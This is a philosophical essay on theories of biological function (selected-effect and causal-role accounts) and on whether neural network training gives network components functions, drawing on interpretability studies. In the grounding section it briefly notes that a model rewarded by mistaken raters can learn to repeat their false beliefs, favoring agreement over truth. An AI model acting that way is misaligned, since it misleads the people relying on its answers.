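In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a formula on which many later accounts build. The function of X is Z if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from the heart's presence. The beating sound also results from the heart's presence, but animals don't have hearts because of the sound. The second condition excludes cases such as oxygen binding to hemoglobin. Oxygen is in the blood because it binds to hemoglobin, but the binding is how oxygen gets there rather than a result of its presence, so it is not oxygen's function.

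Wright meant the formula to cover artifacts as well as organs, which exposed it to counterexamples. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who builds a laser and connects it by a hose to a supply of chlorine gas. The hose breaks, and the escaping gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it. The break remains because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break. Wright's formula therefore makes releasing gas the function of the break, even though the break is a fault with no function.

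Wright's formula, "X is there because it does Z", is too broad, since it fits any case in which a thing's effect happens to keep that thing in place. Wright denied that the formula means that things like X did Z in the past. Millikan (*In Defense of Proper Functions*, 1989) also objects that he never explains how one fact about the present can cause another.

### Selection among copies

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander repaired the account by requiring that a thing with a function come from a line of copies. Roughly, Millikan holds that a thing has F as a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F. Under Neander's 1991 definition, which covers only organisms, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favor the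 underlying genes. (Inclusive fitness counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own.) An effect that meets a definition of this kind is a selected-effect function. The break in the hose has no such function, because it is not a copy of earlier breaks that spread by releasing gas.

Hearts do not copy themselves, so Millikan had to explain in what sense one heart descends from another. Her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, introduced "reproductively established families" to do this. Genes form a first-order family because each gene is a direct copy of an earlier one. Hearts form a higher-order family because genes that descend from one another produce them. In this sense, a foal's heart descends from its mother's.

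A member of such a family has a direct proper function if it meets three conditions. In the case of the foal's heart, they are:

- Some of its ancestors pumped blood.
- Their chambers and valves made them pump, so that this structure went together with pumping across a group that includes the ancestors and also things without the structure.
- This association helps explain why the foal's heart exists.

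Selection enters this account through the comparison with things that lack the structure. Animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring than rivals whose hearts pumped it less well.

Some things with functions are too new to have ancestors that did the same thing. Millikan says they have derived proper functions, which come from the functions of whatever produced them. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains Millikan's example of the honeybee's waggle dance. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance whose form depends on where the nectar is, and other bees fly there. Selection favored the mechanism that produces dances because it sent bees toward whatever source the dancer had found. If today's source lies to the southeast, today's dance has the derived function of sending bees southeast, even if no earlier dance did so.

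Garson finds it inelegant to add derived functions to the theory, and prefers to extend selected-effect functions to cover selection without reproduction. Roloff replies that producing something that matches the circumstances is an ordinary selected function, and that derived functions follow from it.

### Recent selection

Selection can favor a trait for different effects at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of feathers, which may have first spread because of mating displays, then helped animals keep warm, and later helped them control flight. If selection at any time in the past is enough to give a trait a function, display may still be a function of a pigeon's wing feathers.

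Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 "modern history" theory avoids this result by counting only recent selection. Wing feathers are for flight if birds with worse ones have recently left fewer offspring, even if feathers first spread for another reason. On this view, a trait can also lose its function. The ancestors of blind cave fish had eyes that selection favored for seeing, but that selection stopped long ago, so the remnants of those eyes no longer have that function.

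The theory is vague about how recent the selection must be. It also requires recent variation in the trait. If every animal in a population had an equally good version of a trait, there would be no worse versions for selection to remove, and the trait would have no function however useful it was. This is unlikely to happen often for complex organs, because harmful mutations keep appearing.

### How the account does on the three tests

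On this account, citing a trait's function helps explain why the trait is there. In Garson's example, zebras have stripes today partly because earlier zebras' stripes deterred flies. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, notes that such explanations typically concern why a trait persists, not how it first arose.

The account also excludes lucky effects such as holding up glasses, which is not why people have noses.

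Defining functions by their history is most useful for explaining malfunction. A heart with a hole in it has the same ancestry as a healthy one, so its function is to pump even if it can't. Millikan argues that resembling working examples would not be enough to give it that function. Driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar, and a can opener built on a completely new principle is still a can opener even if it can't open cans. A thing can also have a function it rarely performs. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, but enough have done so to explain why males still produce them.

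Millikan adds that people who define purposes by present dispositions end up relying on history anyway. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not under water or after swallowing cyanide. One might say that it runs in normal conditions, but these can't be average conditions, because the average place in the universe is almost empty and close to absolute zero. They can't be the best conditions for mice either, because those would include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that normal conditions have to be something like those in which the behavior helped earlier mice to survive. Appealing to history would also let Nagel's defenders say what counts as interference with the cat at the mousehole, though they would have to stop defining goals by present organization alone.

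Paul Davies objected in 2001 that the account does not allow for malfunction. If a trait belongs to a type because of its function, he argued, then a heart that cannot pump does not belong to the type that selection favored. Ema Sullivan-Bissett's answer in 2017 was to classify traits partly by their structure. Millikan's appeal to descent is another answer, though it leaves borderline cases, such as an organ so malformed that the process that built it barely resembles the usual one.

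### By-products and co-opted traits

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized their colleagues for assuming too readily that selection had favored each trait for some purpose. They compared some traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces left over when a dome rests on arches. Any builder who puts a dome on arches gets these spaces, though the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that the spaces might seem to have been made for them. The redness of blood is a similar by-product, because selection favored hemoglobin for carrying oxygen, and hemoglobin is red.

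The selected-effect account correctly assigns no function to the redness. Under this account, biologists cannot establish a function just by showing that a trait is useful. Rama argues that the usual contrast between functions and lucky accidents is too simple, because some traits are neither and result from structural constraints on how an organism can be built.

A by-product can become useful later. In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for features that now benefit an organism in a way they were not originally selected for. For example, the flexible seams between the bones of a baby mammal's skull let the head change shape during birth. Young birds and reptiles have such seams too, although they only have to break out of an egg, so the seams probably did not evolve to make birth easier. Gould and Vrba reserved the word "function" for what a feature was originally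 selected to do, and called other benefits "effects". On Godfrey-Smith's theory, easing birth could still be a function of the seams if babies whose skulls fused too early have recently survived less often.

In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, Allen and Bekoff accommodate both views by distinguishing function from design. They hold that scratching fleas is one function of a dog's paws, but that the paws are designed for that only if they are specially adapted for it. Much of the disagreement about co-opted traits is then about terminology, because what Gould and Vrba call a function is close to what Allen and Bekoff call design.

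### The first useful mutant

Suppose a mutation produces the first striped zebra, and it has more foals because flies bite it less. No earlier stripes deterred flies, so its stripes have no selected-effect function, although identical stripes on its distant descendants do. Roloff accepts this as a known implication of all such theories. According to *Rethinking Functions*, a blog post by opponents of the account, Hundertmark and colleagues reply that new traits typically arise gradually within an existing lineage, and that a trait has no function if it is too new for selection to have acted on it.

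The first striped zebra has its stripes because of a mutation, so their usefulness does not explain why it has them. Anyone who wants functions to explain why traits are there should be willing to say that these stripes have no function yet. On Tugby's view, a part has a function if it contributes to a goal of the whole, so the first stripes could have a function immediately.

Another case does require a change in the definition. *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (Okasha, 2022) discusses *Daphnia*, small freshwater crustaceans whose young grow "neck-teeth" if they detect chemicals from predators. Neck-teeth protect them and clearly have a function. But an animal could be the first in its line of descent to meet the chemicals, in which case none of its ancestors grew neck-teeth. Okasha solves this by considering the whole ancestral population, in which other animals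 with the same genes did grow neck-teeth and benefit from them.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" has a heart that pumps as well as Davidson's, but it does not descend from earlier hearts. On the selected-effect account, pumping is therefore not its function, and it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. Many philosophers think this shows the account is wrong.

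Millikan discusses a similar double and accepts the result. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even if they use the word "gold" correctly. She means her definition to state what functions turn out to be, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. She does not claim to analyze what people have in mind when they talk about functions. William Harvey identified the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Nothing as complex as a human body has ever appeared without a history of selection, so in practice a thing's present abilities are a reliable sign of its functions.

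Swampman's heart is less like fool's gold than like a perfect forgery of a banknote, which is a forgery only because of its origin. A chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by examining it, but no examination could distinguish Swampman's heart from Davidson's. Still, a doctor would have the same medical reasons to restart either heart, so medicine may rely partly on a notion of function that does not depend on history.

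### The dispute about explanation

In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (2022), Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue that selected-effect functions explain why traits are there only if selection works in an unusually simple way. This challenges the account where it had seemed strongest. Suppose biting flies evolve to prefer whichever pattern is most common among the animals they feed on. Stripes then protect zebras only while striped animals are rare. The definition still implies that stripes are for deterring flies, but this leaves out that stripes spread because they are rare.

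Their main real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. About a quarter of these birds have red heads and higher testosterone than the black-headed birds, which they drive away from nesting holes. But red-headed birds also fight each other, which leaves them less time and energy for their young, so they do worse as they become more common. On the selected-effect account, the raised testosterone is for defeating rivals. That function does not explain why only a quarter of the birds have the trait, or why both types persist.

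Variable environments raise a similar problem. Some annual plants produce seeds that germinate in different years, so one drought does not kill them all. Millikan explains how a trait performs its function by citing the conditions in which it succeeded in the past. Christie and colleagues point out that neither the good years nor the droughts alone can explain why this mixed strategy spread.

Okasha agrees about how the finches evolved but thinks that these critics demand too much of functions. Even in a simple case, the full explanation of a trait includes its genetic basis and the alternatives available to selection. Defeating rivals is still an indispensable part of the explanation for the finches. Okasha finds the account attractive mainly because it makes claims about functions objective. They are objective as long as a population's complete history determines what its traits are for,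 even if no one can infer that history from the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes a similar reply by Garson, who argues that Christie and colleagues have mistaken what functions are supposed to explain. He thinks that in the long debate about final causes, it is often necessary to cite a recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if the full story is more complicated.

Christie and colleagues anticipate the reply that a function need only be part of the explanation, and argue that this would count too many effects as functions. Heart sounds would have a function, for example, because doctors with stethoscopes have saved many lives by listening to them. Kingsbury, who defends the account, is willing to say that any degree of selection is enough for a function. But this does not commit a defender to a function for heart sounds, because saving lives is not the same as selection.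 For heart sounds to have been selected for, people with quieter hearts would have to have left fewer offspring because doctors could not hear them as well.

Dewey asks in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection* why selected effects should be singled out if other factors are equally necessary to explain a trait. One answer is that the other factors are not things the trait does. The rarity of red-headed finches helps explain why they persist, but rarity could not be the function of their testosterone.

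Okasha sees a more serious problem in populations that never settle into a stable mixture. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Aggressive orange males outcompete blue ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones, and yellow males, which look like females, mate undetected in the territories of orange ones. As a result, the share of each type keeps rising and falling in a cycle. The account implies that the orange males' aggression has a function, such as securing a territory with many females, because selection favored it for that effect in parts of the cycle. Okasha thinks this is wrong, since at any time most of the lizards are using a strategy that selection is making rarer. If a trait had to be useful now to have a function, its function would disappear and return with each cycle.

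A defender can reply that orange males would have died out by now without the gains they made when they were doing well. Their past success in securing territories therefore helps explain why they still exist, even while their numbers are falling. It does not explain how common they are at a given moment, so this reply works only if explaining why a trait still exists is enough to establish its function.

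## Whether gradient descent gives functions to what it shapes

Natural selection may not be the only process that gives things functions. Several defenders of the selected-effect account, including Millikan, hold that trial-and-error learning does so too. Suppose a rat tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and keeps pulling the lever because that has brought food. Getting food is then the function of its lever-pulling, although none of its ancestors ever saw a lever. Training a neural network looks similar, which suggests the following argument:

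- If selection or feedback keeps something because of one of its effects, then producing that effect is its function.
- Gradient descent keeps parameters because of their effect on the loss.
- Therefore, the structures that gradient descent produces have functions.

The conclusion follows only if "keeps because of" means the same thing in both premises. In biology the phrase usually means that something lasted or spread while its rivals did not, and it isn't obvious that a parameter has rivals.

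### Selection without copying

Millikan's definition of a direct function applies only to things that descend from earlier things by copying. This excludes synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, because they grow, shrink and disappear but do not copy themselves. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) considers the restriction arbitrary. On his theory, a trait can also get a function by differential retention, meaning that something it did made it last longer than its rivals in the same population.

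Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens. Most neurons in one layer of a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the early 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that if a newborn kitten had one eye covered, most of these neurons came to respond only to the open eye, even after the cover came off. Disuse alone cannot explain this, since kittens with both eyes covered kept neurons that responded to both. Wiesel and Hubel inferred that synapses from the open eye had driven out the others. For Garson, the function of the surviving synapses is to carry visual information, because that is why they survived. Selection among synapses therefore passes the same three tests as natural selection, since it explains why the synapses are there, separates their function from their accidental effects and allows for malfunction.

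Garson holds that Hebb's rule alone creates no new functions, because it involves no competition between synapses. Under the rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron frequently activates another, whether or not any other connection weakens. The biologist Francis Crick complained in 1989 that, at some level of abstraction, all synapse formation looks like selection. Garson (2012) answers him in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* by distinguishing neural selection from neural construction, in which activity builds synapses without competition.

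Retention by itself would also give functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but hardness is not their function. Garson replies that scattered rocks are not a population, because the survival of one makes no difference to the others. Neander then raised the case of a pile in which hard rocks grind down soft ones. Garson responds with a measure called linkage, which he borrows from the philosopher John Matthewson. Linkage is the number of pairs whose members affect each other's chances of survival, divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fiber, but two weeks later only one still does. Linkage among those cells is close to 1, since one can succeed only if the others fail. Garson admits that any cutoff for counting as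 a population would be somewhat arbitrary. If being a population is a matter of degree instead, the rocks in the pile have a very slight function.

### Functions from feedback

On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, learning can give a system functions without a population. He calls an outcome a "stabilized function" of a system if the system produces it now partly because of what happened when it produced that outcome before. Feedback can stabilize outcomes this way. For example, people wearing goggles that shift their view by 15 degrees miss when they reach for a target, but feedback from their errors corrects later attempts, and eventually they touch it again. For Shea, the function of their reaching is to touch the target, even if no synapse outlasted a rival. He also counts natural selection and contributions to an organism's survival as stabilizing processes. He lists the processes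 separately because a general formula would include cases like the gas leak.

Shea attributes stabilized functions to what a whole system does, so a language model could have the function of giving correct answers without each of its parameters having a function. Applying the theory to the parts of a network would require an additional account of how parts get functions from the whole.

González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, define selection broadly enough to cover parts as well. They describe it as a process that reinforces some items and inhibits others because of their effects, as when a gardener keeps flowers and cuts weeds. The items don't have to reproduce. They add that the process should be fairly complex and flexible, and they expect borderline cases. Training is easily complex enough, since it can change billions of parameters by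 different amounts at every step.

These theories were made for organisms, and Garson does not claim that his covers artifacts. But his reasoning makes it difficult to exclude neural networks just because people build them. If requiring copying is arbitrary when retention passes the same tests, anyone who requires living tissue has to explain why that requirement is not arbitrary too.

### Random changes and gradient steps

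Unlike natural selection, gradient descent normally changes a single network, so no population of networks competes. An example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, which starts at 1, and its loss is *w*². One way to train it is to try a random change of +0.01 or −0.01 and keep the change only if the loss falls. The procedure rejects adding 0.01, which raises the loss to 1.0201, and keeps subtracting 0.01, which lowers it to 0.9801. About half of the trials succeed, so *w* falls by 0.005 per trial on average.

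The gradient at *w* = 1 is 2, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.0025 also lowers *w* by 0.005. The two methods move in the same direction, but their speeds can differ. At *w* = 0.5 the random method still averages 0.005 per trial, while the gradient step shrinks to 0.0025. Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved a more general correspondence in 2021. The random method's average path matches gradient descent if all the changes are small enough and the method also accepts some harmful changes, accepting them less often the more harmful they are.

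This correspondence concerns which values the parameters reach, whereas etiological accounts of function concern why they have those values. In the random method, the network with *w* = 0.99 replaces the network with *w* = 1 because it has done better. Gradient descent can move *w* from 1 to 0.99 without running a network with a different value of *w* for comparison, because it uses the effect that a small change would have rather than the effects that past variants had.

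However, the gradient does depend on what the network has done. For a parameter that sets the strength of a connection between two artificial neurons, the gradient is the activity of the sending neuron multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the receiving neuron's input. If the sending neuron was inactive on every example in the batch, the gradient is zero. A parameter therefore changes in response to its part in the network's past performance, so training fits Shea's idea of learning from feedback well. It fits Garson's theory less well, because performance that leads to a correction need not have beaten a rival.

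Gradient descent also changes all the parameters at once, although it calculates each parameter's gradient as if the others would stay fixed. Suppose the loss is (*a* + *b* − 1)² and both parameters start at 0. Each gradient is −2, so a step size of 0.5 moves both parameters to 1. Either change alone would have reduced the loss to 0, but together they leave it at 1. With a smaller step size of 0.1, both parameters move to 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.36.

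This is a reason to be careful about crediting an improvement to one parameter, but it does not distinguish training from natural selection. An animal survives or dies with all its genes together, and a useless variant can spread because it lies next to a useful one on the same chromosome. Gradient descent at least calculates a separate gradient value for every parameter.

In reinforcement learning, a model's possible responses compete with one another. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem with "12" half the time and "14" the other half, and only "12" earns a reward. Training makes "12" more probable, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the alternatives become less probable in total. This is close to how a rat learns by trial and error.

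Next-token prediction is more like imitation. Training makes the word a person wrote more probable, whether or not the model would have produced it. Garson, citing Kingsbury, accepts that an animal can learn by imitating another without anything like selection. So the case for selected functions is stronger for behavior a model learned from rewards than for behavior it learned only from predicting text.

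### How weight decay removes idle parameters

In plain gradient descent, a parameter that never affects the loss always has a gradient of zero, so it stays at its random starting value. It persists, but not because of anything it does. Developers often change this by adding weight decay, which shrinks parameters toward zero at every step:

new *w* = old *w* − step size × (gradient + decay rate × old *w*)

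A parameter *w* stops changing when the decay rate times *w* equals minus the gradient. For example, if the decay rate is 0.1, a parameter can stay at 2 only if its gradient is −0.2, which means that shrinking it slightly would raise the loss. A parameter with a gradient of zero decays toward zero. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay rate of 0.1, it loses 0.003% of its value per step. It halves in about 23,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left.

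A parameter that is still large late in such a run has probably helped lower the loss recently. This resembles Godfrey-Smith's condition that recent selection must have maintained a trait. But some idle parameters will remain, like the remnants of a cave fish's eyes, if the run is short or if developers reduce the step size during training.

Weight decay also resembles the erosion of rocks on a beach, since it wears away some parameters while others last. But parameters affect each other's survival. In the example with a loss of (*a* + *b* − 1)², if *a* has reached 1 and *b* is 0, the gradient of *b* is zero, even though *b* could have reduced the loss just as well. In a large network, changing almost any parameter can change the errors that determine the gradients of the others. The parameters are therefore highly linked, probably much more so than the rocks in the pile.

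High linkage between parameters doesn't mean that some will eliminate others. With a decay rate of 0.1, *a* and *b* both end up at about 0.49, whichever started larger, so both contribute. On a rat's muscle fiber, by contrast, one synapse eliminates the others. Garson allows the members of a population to cooperate instead of competing, so the parameters seem to meet his definition. But he also denies that Hebb's rule creates functions, because it involves no competition. Weight decay does not always produce competition either, which is a problem if competition is essential. But if cooperation is enough, it is less clear why neurons that strengthen each other's connections cannot create a function.

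### Runs, checkpoints and model versions

Populations do exist at a larger scale. Developers train networks with different settings and save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at different stages. They discard some and continue training from others, so a successful checkpoint can have many descendants. This process involves variation, copying and differential survival, as natural selection does. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) models competition between lineages of models under these conditions, and finds that the competition favors those that preserve more of the distinctions needed for accurate prediction.

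This kind of selection acts on whole networks, so it often provides little information about their parts. Suppose a company keeps one of five checkpoints because it writes better programs. All of that checkpoint's parameters survive, including those that play no part in programming. To show that a component was selected for its effect on programming, one would need to show that the checkpoints differed in that component and that the difference affected the company's choice.

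Selection among versions can also favor effects that were never part of the loss, such as low running costs or popularity with customers. A structure might then have one function because of gradient descent and another because of the choice between versions. Garson accepts similar conflicts in biology. In drug addiction, for instance, a brain structure may be functional with respect to neural selection but dysfunctional with respect to natural selection.

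Engineers also copy training algorithms from one project to the next because those algorithms have produced good networks. Millikan could therefore say that gradient descent has a direct function and that the structures it produces have derived functions. Garson expects her to treat new arrangements of synapses the same way. On this account, trained structures would have functions even if no parameter competed with another.

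### Predicting text or tracking the world

Even if a network's internal states have functions, it may be unclear what those functions are. Suppose a state becomes active when a text is about rain. Training may have favored it because it helped predict words or because it carried information about rain. Which one it was matters to teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about. On these theories, the detector that makes a frog snap at flies represents flies because carrying information about flies helped earlier frogs eat. If the detector responds to a pellet, it misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

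Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model's states can represent the world if they carry information about things outside the text and training selected them for doing so. The model's link to the world can be indirect, through human writing, just as people can learn about ancient cities from books. This selection is clearest in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model. When human raters reward accurate answers, states that carry information about the facts are more likely to persist. The model doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, because a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

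Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that gradient descent selects but asks what it selects for. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, whereas a language model's success depends on people's judgments about text, so the model is in contact with the world only through the raters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, reaches the related conclusion that the states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states toward human beliefs.

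Cases in which the raters are wrong support this objection. A frog gets no food from a pellet, however much the pellet looks like a fly. But if raters share a false belief, a model can earn a reward by repeating it, so training favors agreement with the raters over truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that raters are usually right about simple facts, and that this is partly why accurate states persist. Their argument is therefore strongest for subjects on which the raters are reliable.

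Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. It keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, and its associations change only after it is trained on new text from Mars. This example is less persuasive, because a frog's detector would not change on Mars either. On a historical account of function, a state can keep its function in a place where it can no longer perform it. The model's advice could therefore count as misrepresenting Mars, which would require the model's states to represent something.

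The objection also applies less well to training in which no person judges the outcome. When a program runs a model's code and checks the result, the reward depends on what the code does, not on whether a rater believes it will work, though the tests can still be faulty. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots. Training favors some of these models' internal states because they help choose actions that have the right results in the physical world.

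It is more doubtful whether text prediction alone can produce states that represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that there are many more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can save capacity by tracking the situation instead of memorizing sentences. They cite Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found activity patterns in the model that corresponded to the state of each square. When they changed a square's pattern to indicate the other player's piece, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

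This is good evidence that the model uses information about the board. But the moves in a game of Othello completely determine the board, while a sentence about rain can be false or fictional. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer this argument tentatively and find it most plausible in domains with formal rules.

Dalla Riva makes the relationship between prediction and the world more exact. Consider all the situations that a text could be about, and suppose that a network keeps some apart and treats others as the same. Its lowest possible loss in next-token prediction is then:

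lowest loss = uncertainty that would remain if the situation were known + cost of treating different situations as the same

Suppose that rainy and dry days are equally common. After "The street is", the next word is "wet" 90% of the time on rainy days and 10% of the time on dry days. Otherwise it is "dry". A network that distinguishes rainy days from dry ones can achieve an average loss of about 0.33. One that treats them the same can do no better than to give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. Ignoring the weather therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by about 0.37. There would be no increase if people wrote the same words on rainy and dry days.

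Prediction therefore favors keeping situations apart only when the difference between them affects the training text, even if other differences matter later when people use the model. Pressure toward simpler networks also tends to remove distinctions that improve prediction only slightly. The theorem describes the best possible predictor, and Dalla Riva does not claim that gradient descent will find it.

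Predicting text and tracking the world are thus not always rival functions, since a network can predict words by tracking the weather, just as the heart pumps blood by contracting. But the theorem doesn't show that a state has the function of tracking the weather itself. If people regularly wrote that the street was wet on dry days, a network that predicted what they wrote would have the lowest loss. In Dalla Riva's experiments with small networks, the "situations" were the languages of translated books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A text's language is a feature of the text, so these experiments test the mathematics but don't show that prediction produces representations of things outside text.

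*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) questions whether functions should be based on training history at all, and proposes basing them on the intentions of designers and users instead. Researchers who study a network's internal states usually want to explain how those states contribute to the tasks people now use the model for. For example, a state that training favored for predicting text may now help a chatbot answer medical questions. A researcher who wants to prevent wrong answers needs to know about that present contribution, whatever the state's history.

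## The function of a part of a neural network

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) defined a part's function as what it currently contributes to the larger system. The part's origin doesn't matter, so the account applies to hearts, radios and neural networks.

### Explaining a capacity by its parts

Cummins's simplest example is an assembly line. The line can make a complicated product because each worker or machine can do one simpler task, and they do these tasks in a certain order. A worker's function on the line is whichever of his abilities helps explain how the line makes the product. More formally, the function of a part in a system is to do F, relative to an explanation of how the system can do G, if:

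- the part can do F in that system, and
- the explanation is adequate and relies partly on the part's ability to do F.

The circulatory system can carry oxygen and waste around the body partly because the heart can pump, so pumping is the heart's function relative to that explanation. Philosophers call this a causal-role function.

A part can have different functions in different explanations. If a psychologist explained how a mother's heartbeat calms her baby, one function of the heart in that explanation would be to make regular thumps. Cummins thinks "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong only because people normally have circulation in mind.

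A causal-role function doesn't have to help an organism survive or reproduce. Cummins imagines that flying stops helping pigeons, or even harms them slightly, perhaps because they have plenty of food and no serious predators. He would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly, because the wings explain how pigeons fly. On Godfrey-Smith's version of the selected-effect account, the wings would eventually lose this function.

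Cummins also denied that a part's function can explain why the part is present, even by appeal to natural selection. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels the water that seeps into the cell. Some marine protozoans have one too, although they tend to lose water. Cummins argued that a protozoan has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and that selection removes organisms with bad genes but doesn't change what any organism's genes specify. A defender of selected effects can reply that selection still explains why genes for vacuoles are common.

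Training a network differs from evolution because gradient descent changes the parameters of the same network in response to its performance. The causal link that Cummins found missing in evolution therefore exists in training. One could accept that a component's past effects explain its parameters and still use the word "function" only for its present contribution.

### Too many functions and no malfunctions

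Critics complain that this account gives parts too many functions, since almost everything a part does contributes to something. Cummins considers the noise of the circulatory system. Every part makes a sound, and the heart's beating explains why the noise throbs faster or slower. He replies that such an explanation is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' abilities are than the system's, the more they differ in kind from the system's, and the more complex the parts' organization is. Explaining a noise by combining other noises does badly on all three criteria. Cummins admits that this leaves only a difference of degree between good and pointless uses of the word "function".

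Some explanations of neural networks do well by his criteria. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the approximate size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they produced 95, which neither could have produced alone.

The criteria exclude trivial explanations but not harmful effects. *On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet, 2017) points out that certain repeated DNA sequences have a causal role in the development of Huntington's disease, though it would be strange to say that the sequences are there for that purpose. However, being able to describe a component's role in producing a wrong answer is useful to researchers who study a network's errors.

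The other main complaint is that the account does not allow for malfunction, which Cummins accepted. Davies went further and argued that biology does not need the notion. A biologist can explain how a damaged heart affects blood flow without saying that the heart ought to pump better. For Davies, calling the heart defective only expresses what people want or expect from it.

This position is consistent, but it makes the difference between a failing heart and a stone depend on human expectations. Some philosophers have tried to keep a limited notion of malfunction within a causal-role account. A failing heart may still pump well enough if the patient takes medication, so it has the ability to pump, but only under special conditions. This argument works for treatable hearts, but not for a heart that no treatment could make pump again.

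Suppose a component of a network copies the right name on most inputs and the wrong name on a few. On Cummins's account, it has one role in producing the correct answers and another in producing the errors. To call the errors failures of the component, researchers need a further standard, such as what it usually does, what developers want from it or what training favored it for.

### The dispute over junk DNA

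A dispute among geneticists shows how much can depend on the choice of account. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, reported that 80.4% of the human genome had a biochemical function in at least one type of cell. Many biologists had thought that most of it was "junk". The project combined 1,640 datasets, with experiments on 147 types of cell. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein, or showed a repeatable biochemical sign, such as a protein binding to it.

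Estimates based on natural selection are much lower. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) compared pairs of mammal genomes and looked for an excess of long stretches without insertions or deletions, a sign that selection has been removing harmful changes there. They estimated that selection is now preserving 8.2% of human DNA, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. That is about 250 million of the genome's roughly three billion bases (the units of DNA), compared with about 2.4 billion on the ENCODE definition.

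Comparisons between distant relatives give even lower figures, because they miss DNA that became useful recently. Rands and colleagues found that 2.2% of the genome had remained under selection in both humans and mice since their lineages separated. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* used an alignment of 240 mammal genomes and identified 3.5% of human DNA as significantly constrained.

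Doolittle and Brunet argue that the announcements of the end of junk DNA confused two meanings of "function". Biologists had called DNA junk because it lacked a selected effect, and the project's researchers answered them by showing that the DNA was active. Cells are noisy, so some of that activity is probably accidental. Doolittle and Brunet also point out that lungfish can have 36 times as much DNA as humans, while a pufferfish has an eighth as much as humans and roughly the same number of protein-coding genes. Lungfish probably don't need all of their DNA.

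Mattick and Dinger (2013) defend the ENCODE result in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*. They argue that estimates of how much DNA is under selection are circular, because they are based on the assumption that DNA from transposons (sequences that copy themselves around the genome) has no function. If they are right, the true figure could be higher, but biochemical activity still would not be sufficient evidence of selection. The disagreement continues, and *Genomic indicators of gene function* treats a stretch of DNA as "junk" by default until someone demonstrates a function.

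Doolittle and Brunet classify the ENCODE definition as a causal-role one, but it is looser than Cummins's. A protein can bind to DNA without the binding helping to explain anything the cell can do. Counting a network component as functional just because it is sometimes active would be a similar mistake.

### Removing components and swapping their activations

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, usually assign roles to components by experiment. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, often by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and measure how the network's answers change. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, save a component's output from the first run, and insert it into the second. If this makes the second answer resemble the first, the component carried information that distinguished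 the two inputs.

Kevin Wang and colleagues used such methods in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it usually continues with "Mary". They assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detected that John's name appeared twice, others made later heads attend less to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copied the other name.

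This is the kind of explanation Cummins described, in which simple roles combine to produce a more complex ability. The experiments support only causal-role functions, because their results depend entirely on the final parameters.

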